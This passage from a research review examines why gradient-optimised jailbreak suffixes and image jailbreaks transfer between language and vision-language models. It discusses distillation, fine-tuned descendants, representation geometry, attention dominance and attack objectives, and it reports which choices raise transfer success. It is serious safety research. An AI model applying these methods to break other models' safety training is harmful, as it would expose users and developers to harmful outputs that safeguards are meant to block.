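To go beyond this correlation, Angell and colleagues used distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B on replies from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B on replies from Gemma 2 27B. In each case, the trained model was the source and the model it imitated was the target.

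The target replied to about 52,000 instructions, all harmless. Training on these replies alone would have made the source stop refusing, so the researchers mixed in 5,120 refusals that the source itself had written beforehand. The source never learned from the target's response to a harmful request.

Similarity rose in all three pairs. For Gemma and Qwen 2.5 14B it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 to 59 shared neighbours in 100. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between two Llama models had almost no effect on similarity, perhaps because they were already about as similar as this kind of training could make them.

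The researchers then measured transfer in two ways. First, they selected the prompts that were strong jailbreaks on the source from the 10,329 fixed prompts and averaged their success on the target. This average rose during distillation in every pair, though Angell describes the gains for the two pairs of smaller models as a little marginal.

The target did not change during this experiment, so none of the fixed jailbreaks became more effective against it. The average rose because a different set of jailbreaks counted as strong on the source. Suppose ten jailbreaks are strong on the source and four of them work on the target, for a transfer rate of 40%. If distillation makes the source resist three of the six that fail on the target, the rate rises to four in seven, or 57%. A jailbreak's strength on the source is then a better predictor of whether it works on the target.

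Angell gives an example of a source model that became more resistant in this way. One long role-play prompt was among the strongest jailbreaks on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an average grade of nearly 0.9, but was much weaker on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless replies, Qwen resisted the prompt far better. Angell picked this prompt because the gap between the models was unusually large, and is wary of generalizing from it.

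The second measurement bears directly on jailbreak suffixes. The researchers ran GCG on each source model before and after distillation, using the same 313 requests, and tried the suffixes that worked on the source against the target. Suffixes from the distilled source transferred better in all three pairs, whatever threshold was set for a suffix's strength on the source. Angell reports that the improvement was slight for the smallest models, close to 50% for the next pair and larger for the biggest. Because these suffixes were new, the gain can't come merely from re-sorting a fixed set.

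The search also differed from ordinary GCG, which aims only for an agreeable opening. It aimed for a full harmful answer, which the researchers obtained from the distilled model by removing that model's refusal direction. Because the distilled model had learned to write like the target model, the wording of the answer may have suited the target too. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of optimised attack, three pairs of models and one training set-up.

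### Similar representations or similar behaviour?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit the representations that models share. Their main argument is that the source model came to share more of the target's vulnerabilities after learning to imitate its harmless replies, even though it learned nothing directly about how the target handles harmful requests. This imitation should have made little difference if jailbreaks worked only through gaps in each developer's safety training. They attribute jailbreaks to a deeper flaw in how models represent text, which is also why they favour safeguards outside the model.

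One objection is that distillation trains the source to behave like the target, and the change in representations may be a by-product. Harmless replies can reveal habits that matter to a jailbreak, such as how readily a model adopts a role, how literally it follows formatting instructions, and how it begins an answer. A source that picks up these habits could become vulnerable to the same prompts as the target, even if the change in its representations played no part. Gupta and colleagues show that this is possible in principle by constructing two networks that compute the same function through different representations.

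One result favours the objection. If representational similarity drove transfer, the two should rise and level off together, but their curves don't match closely. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model's behaviour. They may be right, but then the similarity score leaves out part of what transfer depends on, and that part could be behaviour.

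Alternatively, further training might make a model a better source of suffixes regardless of which model it imitates. This might be why suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs did well for Zou and colleagues. At Angell's talk, a listener similarly asked whether Qwen had acquired its resistance to the role-play prompt from Llama, or whether any additional training would have had the same effect. Angell said the evidence could not settle the question.

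As a control, the researchers could train the same source model on replies from a third model, then test its suffixes on the original target. If transfer rose as much as before, similarity to the target would not be the reason. Distillation within the Llama family offers another check because it left similarity almost unchanged. If it still raised transfer, something other than the measured similarity must have been responsible.

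### Personas, ciphers and suffixes

The conference version also compares kinds of jailbreak. Persona attacks set the request in a role-play or hypothetical situation, while cipher attacks disguise its text, for instance by encoding it or leaving out the vowels. Angell and colleagues found that persona attacks transfer far more often than cipher attacks. They argue that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

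At least some of the difference has a simpler explanation, which is that a cipher works only if the model can read it. Angell describes a model that misunderstood a request written without vowels and, instead of refusing, gave harmless advice on a related subject. The same cipher can therefore succeed on a model that decodes it well and fail on one that doesn't, however similar the two models' representations of ordinary prompts are. Decoding ability might also contribute to the main correlation, if models of similar ability tend to have similar representations.

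Suffixes do not fit neatly into this contrast. They are not natural language, and Angell reports that they transfer less well than persona attacks. By the conference paper's reasoning, they should depend more on the quirks of individual models. So the strongest support for the similarity account comes from jailbreaks that differ from suffixes in the respect the account treats as important.

Angell also suspects that different jailbreaks work by different mechanisms. Angell suggests that persona attacks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to be harmless. Angell accepts the evidence of Arditi and colleagues that suffixes suppress the refusal direction, and links this to superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so that the features overlap and can interfere. A string of odd tokens might then cancel the refusal signal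 by accident.

Superposition could help specify the flaw that the similarity account leaves unspecified. If two models packed their features together in the same way, the same tokens might interfere with refusal in both. The nearest-neighbour score can't show whether two models pack features the same way, because it measures which prompts lie close together, not which features overlap.

### From a parent model to its fine-tuned descendants

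A model and its fine-tuned copies should be among the most similar pairs of models, and developers often build products by fine-tuning an open model for a particular task. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether suffixes still work after such fine-tuning. They started with eight safety-trained open chat models, here called parents. They fine-tuned each parent separately on five datasets, including general instructions, programming and school mathematics, and used GCG to make suffixes for requests from AdvBench.

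Suffixes from a model's parent transferred to it significantly better than suffixes from unrelated parents. The table gives average success rates (%) on each parent's five descendants for a set of 100 requests. The middle column is for suffixes optimised on a group of models that the researchers chose without regard to the parent.

| Parent | Suffixes from the parent | Suffixes from the group | Suffixes from the descendant itself |
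|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 24.4 | 40.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 0.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 1.4 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 17.2 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.8 | 9.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.0 | 2.8 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 24.4 | 9.8 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 39.6 | 21.8 | 70.2 |

The parent was a better source than the group in six of the eight cases, often by a wide margin. Descendants of Llama 2 7B were the clearest exception, perhaps because the group included a close relative of that model. Suffixes from the parent were still only about a third to just over half as successful as suffixes made on the descendant itself. Some of that shortfall comes from suffixes that had already failed on the parent, since the researchers counted a transfer only if the suffix worked on both models. These results are consistent with the weak transfer to fine-tuned copies in *Snare*.

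Tan and colleagues then asked whether they could predict from the parent's activations which suffixes would transfer. They used a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's values and compares it with a threshold. They trained the probe on results from four descendants and tested it on the fifth, giving it only the parent's activations. For Llama 2 7B, the probe's accuracy rose with depth and stayed at about 75% or higher from roughly the fifteenth layer. This held even when only the fifth descendant had learned mathematics.

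Unlike the suffix push that Ball and colleagues measured, this prediction doesn't require running the target model. It also held for a model that wasn't used to fit the probe, whereas the correlation that Angell and colleagues reported has not yet been tested this way.

But the probe's 75% accuracy may be no better than always predicting failure. Only 24.4% of the parent's suffixes transferred in the Llama 2 7B results above, so always predicting failure would be right 75.6% of the time if the probe's data had the same mix. The rise in accuracy with depth suggests that the probe did learn something, because a constant guess would do equally well at every layer.

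Tan and colleagues also searched for suffixes that move the parent's activations in the directions the probes had found, as well as in a direction associated with jailbreaking the parent. On descendants of Llama 2 7B, these suffixes succeeded 69.6% of the time, compared with 24.4% for ordinary GCG suffixes. The new search also differed from GCG in how it generated and selected candidates, so not all of the gain can be attributed to the directions. Still, the gain suggests that the probes found more than an accidental pattern in the data.

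Tan and colleagues propose that fine-tuning on harmless tasks leaves the safety-related part of a model's activation space largely unchanged. A suffix that pushes the parent model's activations out of this region would then have the same effect in models fine-tuned from it. This proposal combines the similarity account with something close to the refusal direction account, because similarity between the models matters only in the part of the activation space that governs refusal.

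However, transfer between parents and descendants is a poor test of which account is right. A parent and its descendant share a tokenizer and begin with identical weights, so they probably also have similar gradients, refusal directions and behaviour, and every account predicts some transfer between them. Differences in similarity between models also can't explain the probe's success, because the probe distinguishes between suffixes tried on the same descendant. Explaining its success requires identifying how those suffixes differ, which a single similarity score for each pair of models cannot do.

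## The account from shared behaviour instead of shared geometry

A suffix reaches the target model only as text. The target splits that text into its own tokens, then computes its own activations and reply. If two models respond alike to the same text, the same suffixes should work on both, even if the models represent that text differently. On this account, transfer requires similar behaviour, and any similarity in activations is at most a by-product.

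Gupta and colleagues give the fullest defence of this idea. They distinguish attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations, which directly change vectors inside the model. They argue that input attacks can transfer between models with unrelated internal geometries, while representation attacks generally transfer only when the geometries align.

### Two networks with the same outputs

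The argument starts from the pair of networks in the opening section, the first of which computes w · φ(x). To build the second, take any invertible matrix A and give the network the activations A⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Aᵀw, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Its output is

(Aᵀw) · (A⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (AA⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The matrices cancel for every x, including one that an attacker has altered, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both outputs. Unlike the first-order argument about gradients, this holds for large changes as well as small ones, including the long jumps between tokens.

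Suppose the attacker adds a vector u to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by w · u, and the second's changes by (Aᵀw) · u, which equals w · (Au). A does not cancel this time, because the second network did not compute u.

In a two-dimensional example, the first network has weights (3, 4). The second has the same activations rotated by 90 degrees, and its weights are (−4, 3).

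| | Activations in network 1 | Output | Activations in network 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (2, 1) | 10 | (−1, 2) | 10 |
| Altered input | (2.6, 1.8) | 15 | (−1.8, 2.6) | 15 |
| Original input, with (0.6, 0.8) added to the activations | (2.6, 1.8) | 15 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 10 |

Both attacks put the first network in the same state and raise its output by 5. Only the change to the input affects the second network.

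### How much survives a random rotation

A 90-degree rotation is a special case, so Gupta and colleagues worked out what happens when the second network's activations differ from the first's by a random rotation Q, with every orientation equally likely.

An attacker who may add a vector of length e to the first network's activations does best by adding it along w, which raises the output by e‖w‖. Let θ be w scaled to a length of 1. The same vector changes the second network's output by e‖w‖ (θ · Qθ), so the fraction of the effect that survives is

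R = θ · Qθ.

Because Q is random, Qθ is equally likely to point in any direction. R is therefore one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. If the activations have H dimensions, the squares of the vector's H coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/H. R itself averages 0, since positive and negative values are equally likely, and its standard deviation is 1/√H. In a space with many dimensions R is close to normally distributed, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) or about 0.8 standard deviations. So

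average size of R ≈ √(2 / (πH)).

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have 4,096 dimensions, which gives R a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156, and an average size of about 0.0125. On average, the effect on the second network is about 1.25% as large as the original, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. The proof also shows that the chance of |R| exceeding t is at most 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). For t = 0.1, that is less than three in a billion.

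These two networks would get a perfect score on the nearest-neighbour measure that Angell and colleagues used, because that measure ignores rotations, but the attack on activations still fails. Gupta and colleagues use "geometric alignment" to mean that the two models' coordinates match, which is a much stricter condition than having the same inputs lie close together in both models.

### Classifiers, soft prompts and text suffixes

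Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten image classifiers with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Changes to the images designed to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Changes to the activations at various layers worked on the source classifier but failed on the others. This is their cleanest experiment because it used the same classifiers for both kinds of attack.

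For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, each a series of 80 vectors fed into the model's first layer where token embeddings would normally go. These vectors need not match any real token's embedding, so there is no text to type into another model. The vectors themselves fit only models with the same embedding dimension, so they sorted eight Llama, Mistral and Qwen models into three groups, with 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. They optimised soft prompts to draw harmful answers from one model and tried them on the others in its group. Success on the source model varied widely with the random starting point, but even the strong soft prompts had almost no effect on the other models.

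The comparison with text is weaker here because Gupta and colleagues compare these failures with the transfer that Zou and colleagues reported in 2023, and don't report results for text suffixes on the same eight models. Suffixes often failed in the tests by Meade and colleagues, so text might have failed on several of these pairs too.

They did test text suffixes on vision-language models (VLMs), which accept pictures as well as text. They took 16 VLMs that combine existing image encoders with existing language models, used GCG to optimise a suffix on two of them at a time, and tried it on the other 14 without a picture. The success rate of a single suffix ranged from 0 to 100% across these targets. Transfer appeared stronger to VLMs whose language models belonged to the same family as the source's, while sharing an image encoder seemed to make little or no difference.

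Text suffixes can transfer between these models, but success rates range from 0 to 100%, so attacking the input does not guarantee transfer. The high rates may not carry over to ordinary chat models. Several of the VLMs are closely related, and turning a language model into a VLM can undo part of its safety training, which would make the targets easier to jailbreak.

### Why image jailbreaks mostly fail to transfer

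Gupta and colleagues arrived at their distinction by trying to explain why image jailbreaks rarely transfer. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested such jailbreaks on more than 40 VLMs. They optimised images to make a VLM give harmful answers, and used a language model to score how harmful and useful the answers were. Every image worked on the VLM it was optimised on, across many different requests. Almost none worked on any other VLM, even one with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight VLMs at once worked on all eight but still failed on VLMs outside the group.

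They found partial transfer only between near-copies. In one test, the VLMs started from identical weights and some then received extra training data. An image optimised on one VLM raised the harmfulness score on the others from about 15% to between 40 and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the VLM it was optimised on. In another test, an image optimised on a VLM after one pass through its training data had little effect on the same VLM after three passes, raising the score from about 30% to about 40%. Combining eight close relatives of the target brought transfer almost to the maximum, but nothing transferred to a VLM that had started from the same weights and gone through two stages of training instead of one.

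The exception points to the projector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can take in place of token embeddings. The first of the two stages trains the projector while the language model stays fixed, so the projector ends up different. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that how image information enters the language model plays a critical part in transfer.

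Gupta and colleagues turned this into a general explanation. The language model's native input is text, and an image reaches it much as a soft prompt would, as vectors in coordinates that each projector has learned separately. They compared VLMs of equal width on 100 pictures and found that no two had similar activations just after the projector. By the last layer, VLMs built on the same language model had become highly similar again. When the researchers skipped the projector and optimised the vectors behind it, the attack did transfer to other VLMs. (What transferred was therefore a set of internal vectors, and nobody had an actual picture that would produce them in every model.)

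Soft prompts also transferred between models whose coordinates matched. Gupta and colleagues tested 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, made by fine-tuning it on three datasets and saving it at intervals. Soft prompts transferred consistently between these versions, often with no loss of success. For the same text, the activations of any two versions had a cosine above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models. A second measure, which ignores rotations, was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions but also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. We would expect this from the rotation argument, since a similar layout doesn't help a soft prompt if the coordinates differ. But the fine-tuned versions also behave alike, so we can't tell from these results whether shared geometry or shared behaviour explains the transfer.

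A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls geometric alignment "the deciding mechanism" and reports that aligning representations restores transfer for both image jailbreaks and attacks on a language model's activations. This doesn't make it a geometric account of suffixes, because the same abstract says that attacks in a shared input space, including text, "transfer readily".

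Images may also fail to transfer for a reason unrelated to coordinates. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that an image search has far more freedom than a suffix search. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allow about 10¹⁰⁴ suffixes. There are about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits quirks of a single VLM, or of eight at once. This would also explain why attacking eight VLMs took no longer than attacking one.

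If that is right, restricting the search should improve transfer even without changing the projectors. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained image jailbreaks that transfer strongly from a single source model, and they attributed the earlier failures to overfitting to the source. Different projectors therefore make transfer harder but don't rule it out.

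Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) provide a harder case in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*. They attacked Chameleon, a family of models that turn images into tokens and have no projector of the usual kind. The source model was the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two target models answered. LLaVA 1.6 is a VLM with a projector.

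| | Chameleon 30B | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Images | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Best of three text suffixes | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| Worst of three text suffixes | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The best images worked on 72.5% of new requests to the source model, more than any text suffix. LLaVA is the more informative target because text suffixes from the same source transfer to it, while images don't. Even so, one of the three suffixes did slightly worse on LLaVA than no attack.

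The failure on the larger Chameleon model is hard to reconcile with the explanation from projectors. If images enter both models as tokens, they should behave more like text. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the two models represent images too differently for the attack to transfer, but they didn't measure this. It's also possible that nothing transfers well to this target, since text suffixes did little better. The image search also relied on a continuous approximation of the step that produces the tokens. On the source model, images from one version of the search succeeded for 70% of requests with the approximation and for none without it. Images from another version still succeeded for 47.5% without it, so the approximation can't account for every failure.

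### Where the proof stops

The proof applies to images as well as text. A VLM takes both pixels and text as input, so if two VLMs computed the same function of that input, every image jailbreak would transfer between them. Image jailbreaks fail to transfer, which means that the VLMs respond differently to strange pictures. Calling an image a representation attack describes where that difference arises, but the proof can't be used to predict which inputs real models will agree on.

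The same uncertainty applies to suffixes. No two chat models compute the same function, and we have least reason to expect them to agree on gibberish, which is rare in training data and which no developer tests systematically. Close agreement on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that they will agree on the strings an optimiser finds. Suppose a source model complies with a harmful request when given 10 of every million suffixes, and the target responds as the source does to 99.9% of all suffixes. The two still disagree on 1,000 in every million, so the target could refuse the request with all 10 suffixes that work on the source.

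Models can behave alike on ordinary inputs and still respond differently to attacks. The Llama 2 base model that Meade and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers of Llama 2 Chat refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as its teacher, yet GCG broke it quickly. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows this more clearly in a toy experiment. Small networks learned to pick the class with the most evidence in an input, after compressing that input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. All the networks were more than 95% accurate, so they mostly gave the same answers, but when the parts of the input varied independently during training, attacks on one network worked on another only 5% of the time.

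If "behaviour" includes behaviour on suffixes, the account predicts transfer from the thing it is meant to explain. To be informative, it needs a measure of agreement between models on other inputs, such as harmful requests followed by random, unoptimised strings. A researcher could compare the probability each model assigns to a compliant opening across thousands of such strings, then test whether agreement on them predicts how well suffixes transfer between new pairs of models. None of the experiments above does this.

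The premise of a shared input is also only partly true. Models from different developers share only the characters, although *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* describes text as entering models through "a shared, discrete tokenizer". The suffixes that Nurlanov and colleagues found kept more of their tokens under a different tokenizer than the limited overlap between vocabularies suggests. Token consistency across tokenizers was 84.0% for suffixes from several source models together and 81.1% for those from a single one. A target therefore receives much of the same token sequence, but the lost part may be enough to make some suffixes fail.

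Identical functions would also mean equal transfer in both directions. Wertheizer and colleagues found a large imbalance among chat models built on Mistral. Suffixes from Hermes-2 succeeded 58% of the time on Zephyr and 75% on NeuralChat, but suffixes from Zephyr and NeuralChat succeeded only 11% and 13% of the time on Hermes-2. Ball and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. An account based on approximate agreement can allow for this by adding that some models need a stronger push before they comply. Its success then depends partly on differences in resistance between the models, as it does for the geometric accounts.

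### Why would models agree on gibberish?

Gupta and colleagues show that a suffix transfers if two models respond to it alike. They don't explain why models from different developers would respond alike to a string that no person would write.

Different models respond similarly to some garbled text that has nothing to do with refusal. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) used GCG to find garbled versions of 100 everyday instructions that made Vicuna produce much the same replies as the originals. They then gave the garbled prompts to other models and had GPT-4 rate the replies. Gemini Pro answered the original instruction faithfully in 75 cases, GPT-4 in 62 and Claude 3 Haiku in 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna 7B itself.

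Llama 2 7B got the top rating for 64 of them, nearly as many as Vicuna. Yet Meade and colleagues found no source, Vicuna included, whose jailbreak suffixes transferred to it. Llama 2 evidently reads a good deal of Vicuna's gibberish much as Vicuna does and still refuses. General agreement on strange text is therefore a poor guide to whether a jailbreak will transfer. (The two kinds of string differ, though. Many searches by Melamed and colleagues started from an intelligible prompt, and the results often kept telling words. The garbled version of a question about aerating soil still contained "aerate soil".)

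#### Shared training data

The most obvious reason models agree is that developers train them on much of the same public text. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) suggests that machine-made prompts transfer because models share a common architecture and some of their web data. In its experiments, such prompts became effective only with training, so the architecture alone can't explain the transfer.

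On this view, the strings look meaningless to people but carry meaning for the models. *Talking Nonsense* (2024) found that optimised gibberish is more predictable than random strings of tokens, though less so than natural text. Some of the most frequent tokens in the gibberish also suggested Wikipedia and news sites, which most training sets probably include, so it may work through associations that many models have learned. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) argues that models can recover the intended order of scrambled keywords. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports an earlier finding that the machine-made prompts that transfer best contain more English words and depend less on word order. This may be because English words mean roughly the same thing to every model, whereas an odd fragment may have an effect specific to one.

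This resembles Ilyas and colleagues' explanation of attacks on image classifiers, in which the attacks exploit faint patterns that do predict the label. But most of this evidence concerns prompts that ask for something or steer a reply. It is easier to see how leftover English words could convey a topic than how they could stop a refusal.

Stevinson and colleagues propose a mechanism for transfer, at least for toy networks. They argue that attacks exploit superposition, the overlap between features that Angell also mentions. They hypothesise that networks separate features that often occur together. If so, patterns in the data would determine which features overlap. They trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data and measured transfer between 45 pairs of networks for each kind.

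| Training data | Arrangement of features | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Parts vary independently | Differs from network to network | 5% |
| Parts vary in pairs | Partly fixed | 33% |
| All parts follow one common pattern | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

So common data can make separate networks share a weakness, but only if the data have enough structure to force one arrangement of features. Like Gupta and colleagues, Stevinson and colleagues prove that rotating the features leaves the best attack on the input unchanged. But geometry still matters in their networks, because the angles between features, which don't depend on the model's coordinates, determine how a network behaves on inputs that weren't in its training data. If chat models work the same way, shared geometry would explain the shared behaviour, and the two accounts would be compatible. However,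 the transfer rates come from very small linear networks. The study also found consistent overlaps in larger image classifiers, but it includes no language models that refuse requests.

Shared data can't fully explain transfer in text. Melamed and colleagues also tested Pythia, a series of language models that differ in size but were trained on the same data in the same order. Garbled prompts from the larger models worked very well on the smaller ones, while those from the smaller models transferred less well to the larger ones. The data were the same in both directions, so the difference must come from the models' size and what it allowed them to learn. Members of the Mistral family also share a base model, and therefore its training data, but later training left Hermes-2 much harder to attack with the other members' suffixes than they are to attack with suffixes from Hermes-2.

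#### Training on another model's outputs

Developers also train models on other models' replies, which copies behaviour directly. This could explain transfer between particular pairs of models that shared web text can't explain, and Zou and colleagues suggested it as the reason for transfer between Vicuna and ChatGPT. The best support comes from the distillation experiment by Angell and colleagues, in which suffixes transferred better after the source model had been trained on the target's harmless replies.

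Such training teaches a model to imitate its teacher's responses to ordinary requests, but it's unclear how far the imitation extends to gibberish. Even a shared teacher doesn't guarantee transfer. Both Vicuna models were trained on ChatGPT's outputs, and each is easy to jailbreak with suffixes optimised against it, yet Meade and colleagues found almost no transfer between them.

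## Accounts from attention and from the attack's objective

One further explanation of transfer is that a strong suffix takes up most of the attention of the last tokens before the reply, leaving little for the harmful request. Another attributes failures on new models to the search, which fits suffixes too closely to the wording of the source model's replies. Neither explanation has a close counterpart in image classifiers, because they receive no separate request for an attack to draw attention away from, and they output a label instead of a sentence.

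### How a suffix can dominate attention

In each layer, several attention heads each compute a weighted sum of vectors for a token, with one vector from every token up to and including itself. Each head has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1, so increasing one token's weight reduces the total weight on the others. The model adds up the heads' outputs to get the token's attention term.

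Write y for the whole attention term at the last template token before the reply, and y_S for the part that comes from the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues measure the suffix's dominance with a score based on the dot product. In simplified form, as a share of the total, it is

D = (y_S · y) / (y · y).

The score is close to 1 if the suffix contributes almost everything and negative if its contribution opposes the rest. It is more informative than the attention weights alone, because a token can have a large weight but a vector too short to matter.

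Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, and the request contributes (1, 2), the suffix (6, 2) and the template (1, 0). The total is (8, 4), and its dot product with itself is 80. The suffix's dot product with the total is 56, so its dominance is 56/80, or 0.7. The request has a dominance of 0.2 and the template 0.1.

### The evidence from Gemma 2

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the 1,200 suffixes that they had made on a small Gemma 2 model. When they cut the flow of information from the suffix to the last template tokens, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Some effect was bound to appear, because attention is the only part of the model that moves information between tokens. But the reply's tokens could still attend to the suffix, and that was evidently not enough. The suffix has to act before the reply begins, which fits the evidence that safety training mainly affects the reply's first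 few tokens.

Dominance had a correlation of 0.55 with universality across the suffixes, so it accounts for about 30% (0.55²) of the variation in universality between them.

Two interventions make it more likely that dominance is a cause. In the first, Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the search to favour dominance, and universality rose up to fivefold in some cases with no extra computation. Ball and colleagues got much less from rewarding the suffix push, although they used a different model and the fivefold gain is a best case. The second intervention, a defence that weakens the dominant contributions to the last template tokens, cut the success rate from 60% to between 9% and 24%, while performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 2% or less. The remaining successes may come from suffixes that still dominate attention or that work in some other way.

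All of this concerns universality within one model, not transfer between models. But it helps explain why one string of gibberish lowers refusal on many different requests, which the refusal direction account left open. A suffix that draws the model's attention away from the request doesn't need to fit the request's content.

The suffix draws attention away from the request at the last tokens of the chat template, which determine how the reply begins. The model can still answer the request because, once the reply has begun, its tokens can attend to the request directly. GCG's usual target also makes the opening repeat the request.

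### From attention to the suffix push

Attention and the suffix push may be two stages of the same process. Let α_j be the weight that a head gives to token j, u_j the vector it takes from that token, and v the refusal direction. The head's output along the refusal direction is then

y · v = Σ α_j (u_j · v).

A suffix can lower this sum by reducing the attention weight on the request or by adding vectors that point away from refusal. The table shows both effects for a hypothetical attention head, where vectors from the request have a value of 10 along the refusal direction and vectors from the template have a value of 0.

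| Added text | Weight on request | Weight on added text | Value of added text along v | Head's output along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | | | 6.0 |
| Random string | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Suffix A | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Suffix B | 0.30 | 0.50 | −3.6 | 1.2 |

Both suffixes lower the output by 4.8, which is this head's contribution to the suffix push. Suffix A does this only by drawing attention away from the request. Suffix B draws away less attention, but its own vectors also work against refusal. Blocking attention to the suffix would return the output to 6 in both cases, so the test on Gemma 2 can't distinguish these two mechanisms. A better test would keep the attention weights fixed and delete only the suffix's own vectors. The output would then stay at 1.2 with suffix A and rise to 3 with suffix B.

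Arditi and colleagues tested one suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat and saw a shift of attention that looks like crowding out. The shift occurred in the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction on harmful requests, and the contribution of those heads fell sharply.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* provides some evidence for the other route. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionate attention from later tokens, as punctuation marks and template tokens often do. The study found that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, and that the sinks change activations along the refusal direction, gradually weakening refusal across layers. Strengthening the sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate of 5% to about 19%.

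If attention does come first, a suffix might fail on a target because it doesn't capture attention there.

### Does a suffix dominate attention in other models?

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) looked for the same pattern in four open models from different developers. It divided the attention that the harmful request receives with a suffix by the attention it receives alone, so a ratio of 1 means that the suffix takes no attention from the request. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers was about 0.8 at the start of a GCG search and about 0.3 at the end. Any added text takes some attention, which explains why the ratio starts below 1. But the suffix stayed the same length throughout the search, so length can't explain the later drop. The other three models showed the same trend.

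Hu and colleagues also took finished jailbreaks and replaced part of the added text with a placeholder. The more of the added text they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. This is still a correlation, since removing parts of a suffix also weakens its other effects. A defence that concentrates attention also lowered the success rate, and they give two possible explanations. Attention may return to the request and trigger a refusal, or it may settle on the suffix and leave the model unable to give a relevant answer. Only the first explanation would show that the attack had worked because the request lost attention.

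This study attacked each of its four models with suffixes optimised against that model. The models fail in a similar way, but this doesn't show that one suffix would make them all fail. To explain transfer, researchers would also need to find that suffixes that dominate attention in the target model succeed there more often, and that those that dominate attention in the source model also dominate it in the target. Neither the work on Gemma 2 nor that of Hu and colleagues tests the second point.

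If punctuation attracts attention in most models, a suffix that relies on it might capture attention in several. But developers use different chat templates, so the tokens that a suffix has to dominate differ from model to model. OpenChat and the Starling models share a template, which might help suffixes transfer between them.

### Fitting the source model's wording

GCG's loss depends on how a model words its reply as well as on whether it complies. A model that always complies with a request but uses the required opening in only 1% of its replies would have a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. A model that complies only 10% of the time, but always uses the required opening when it does, would have a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. By this measure, the second model is closer to being jailbroken, although it refuses nine times out of ten.

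Some of a suffix's tokens may therefore serve mainly to get the source model to use the right phrase. On a target model that words its replies differently, those tokens may do nothing or hinder the attack. This would be a form of overfitting, which Zou and colleagues had already suspected.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, found that a less rigid attack objective raised the average success rate on seven target models from 18.4% to 50.3%, with Llama 3 8B as the source model in both cases. The models were the same, so the similarity of their representations and the match between their refusal directions didn't change and can't account for the increase.

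Transfer also varies between repeated runs of the same search. With the ordinary objective, the success rate on GPT-3.5 averaged 46.8% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. The source and target were the same each time, so the differences must come from the strings that the search happened to find.

Geometry could still explain why some targets are harder than others. Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-4 were the three most resistant targets under both objectives. Their success rates were below 6% under the old objective and 11 to 21% under the new one, where the other four targets ranged from 59 to 88%. Weaker similarity to Llama 3 could account for this gap, but these three models may instead refuse more firmly whatever the source. The results also don't count against geometric measures that describe a suffix rather than a pair of models, because the new strings may have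 had a larger suffix push in both the source and the targets.

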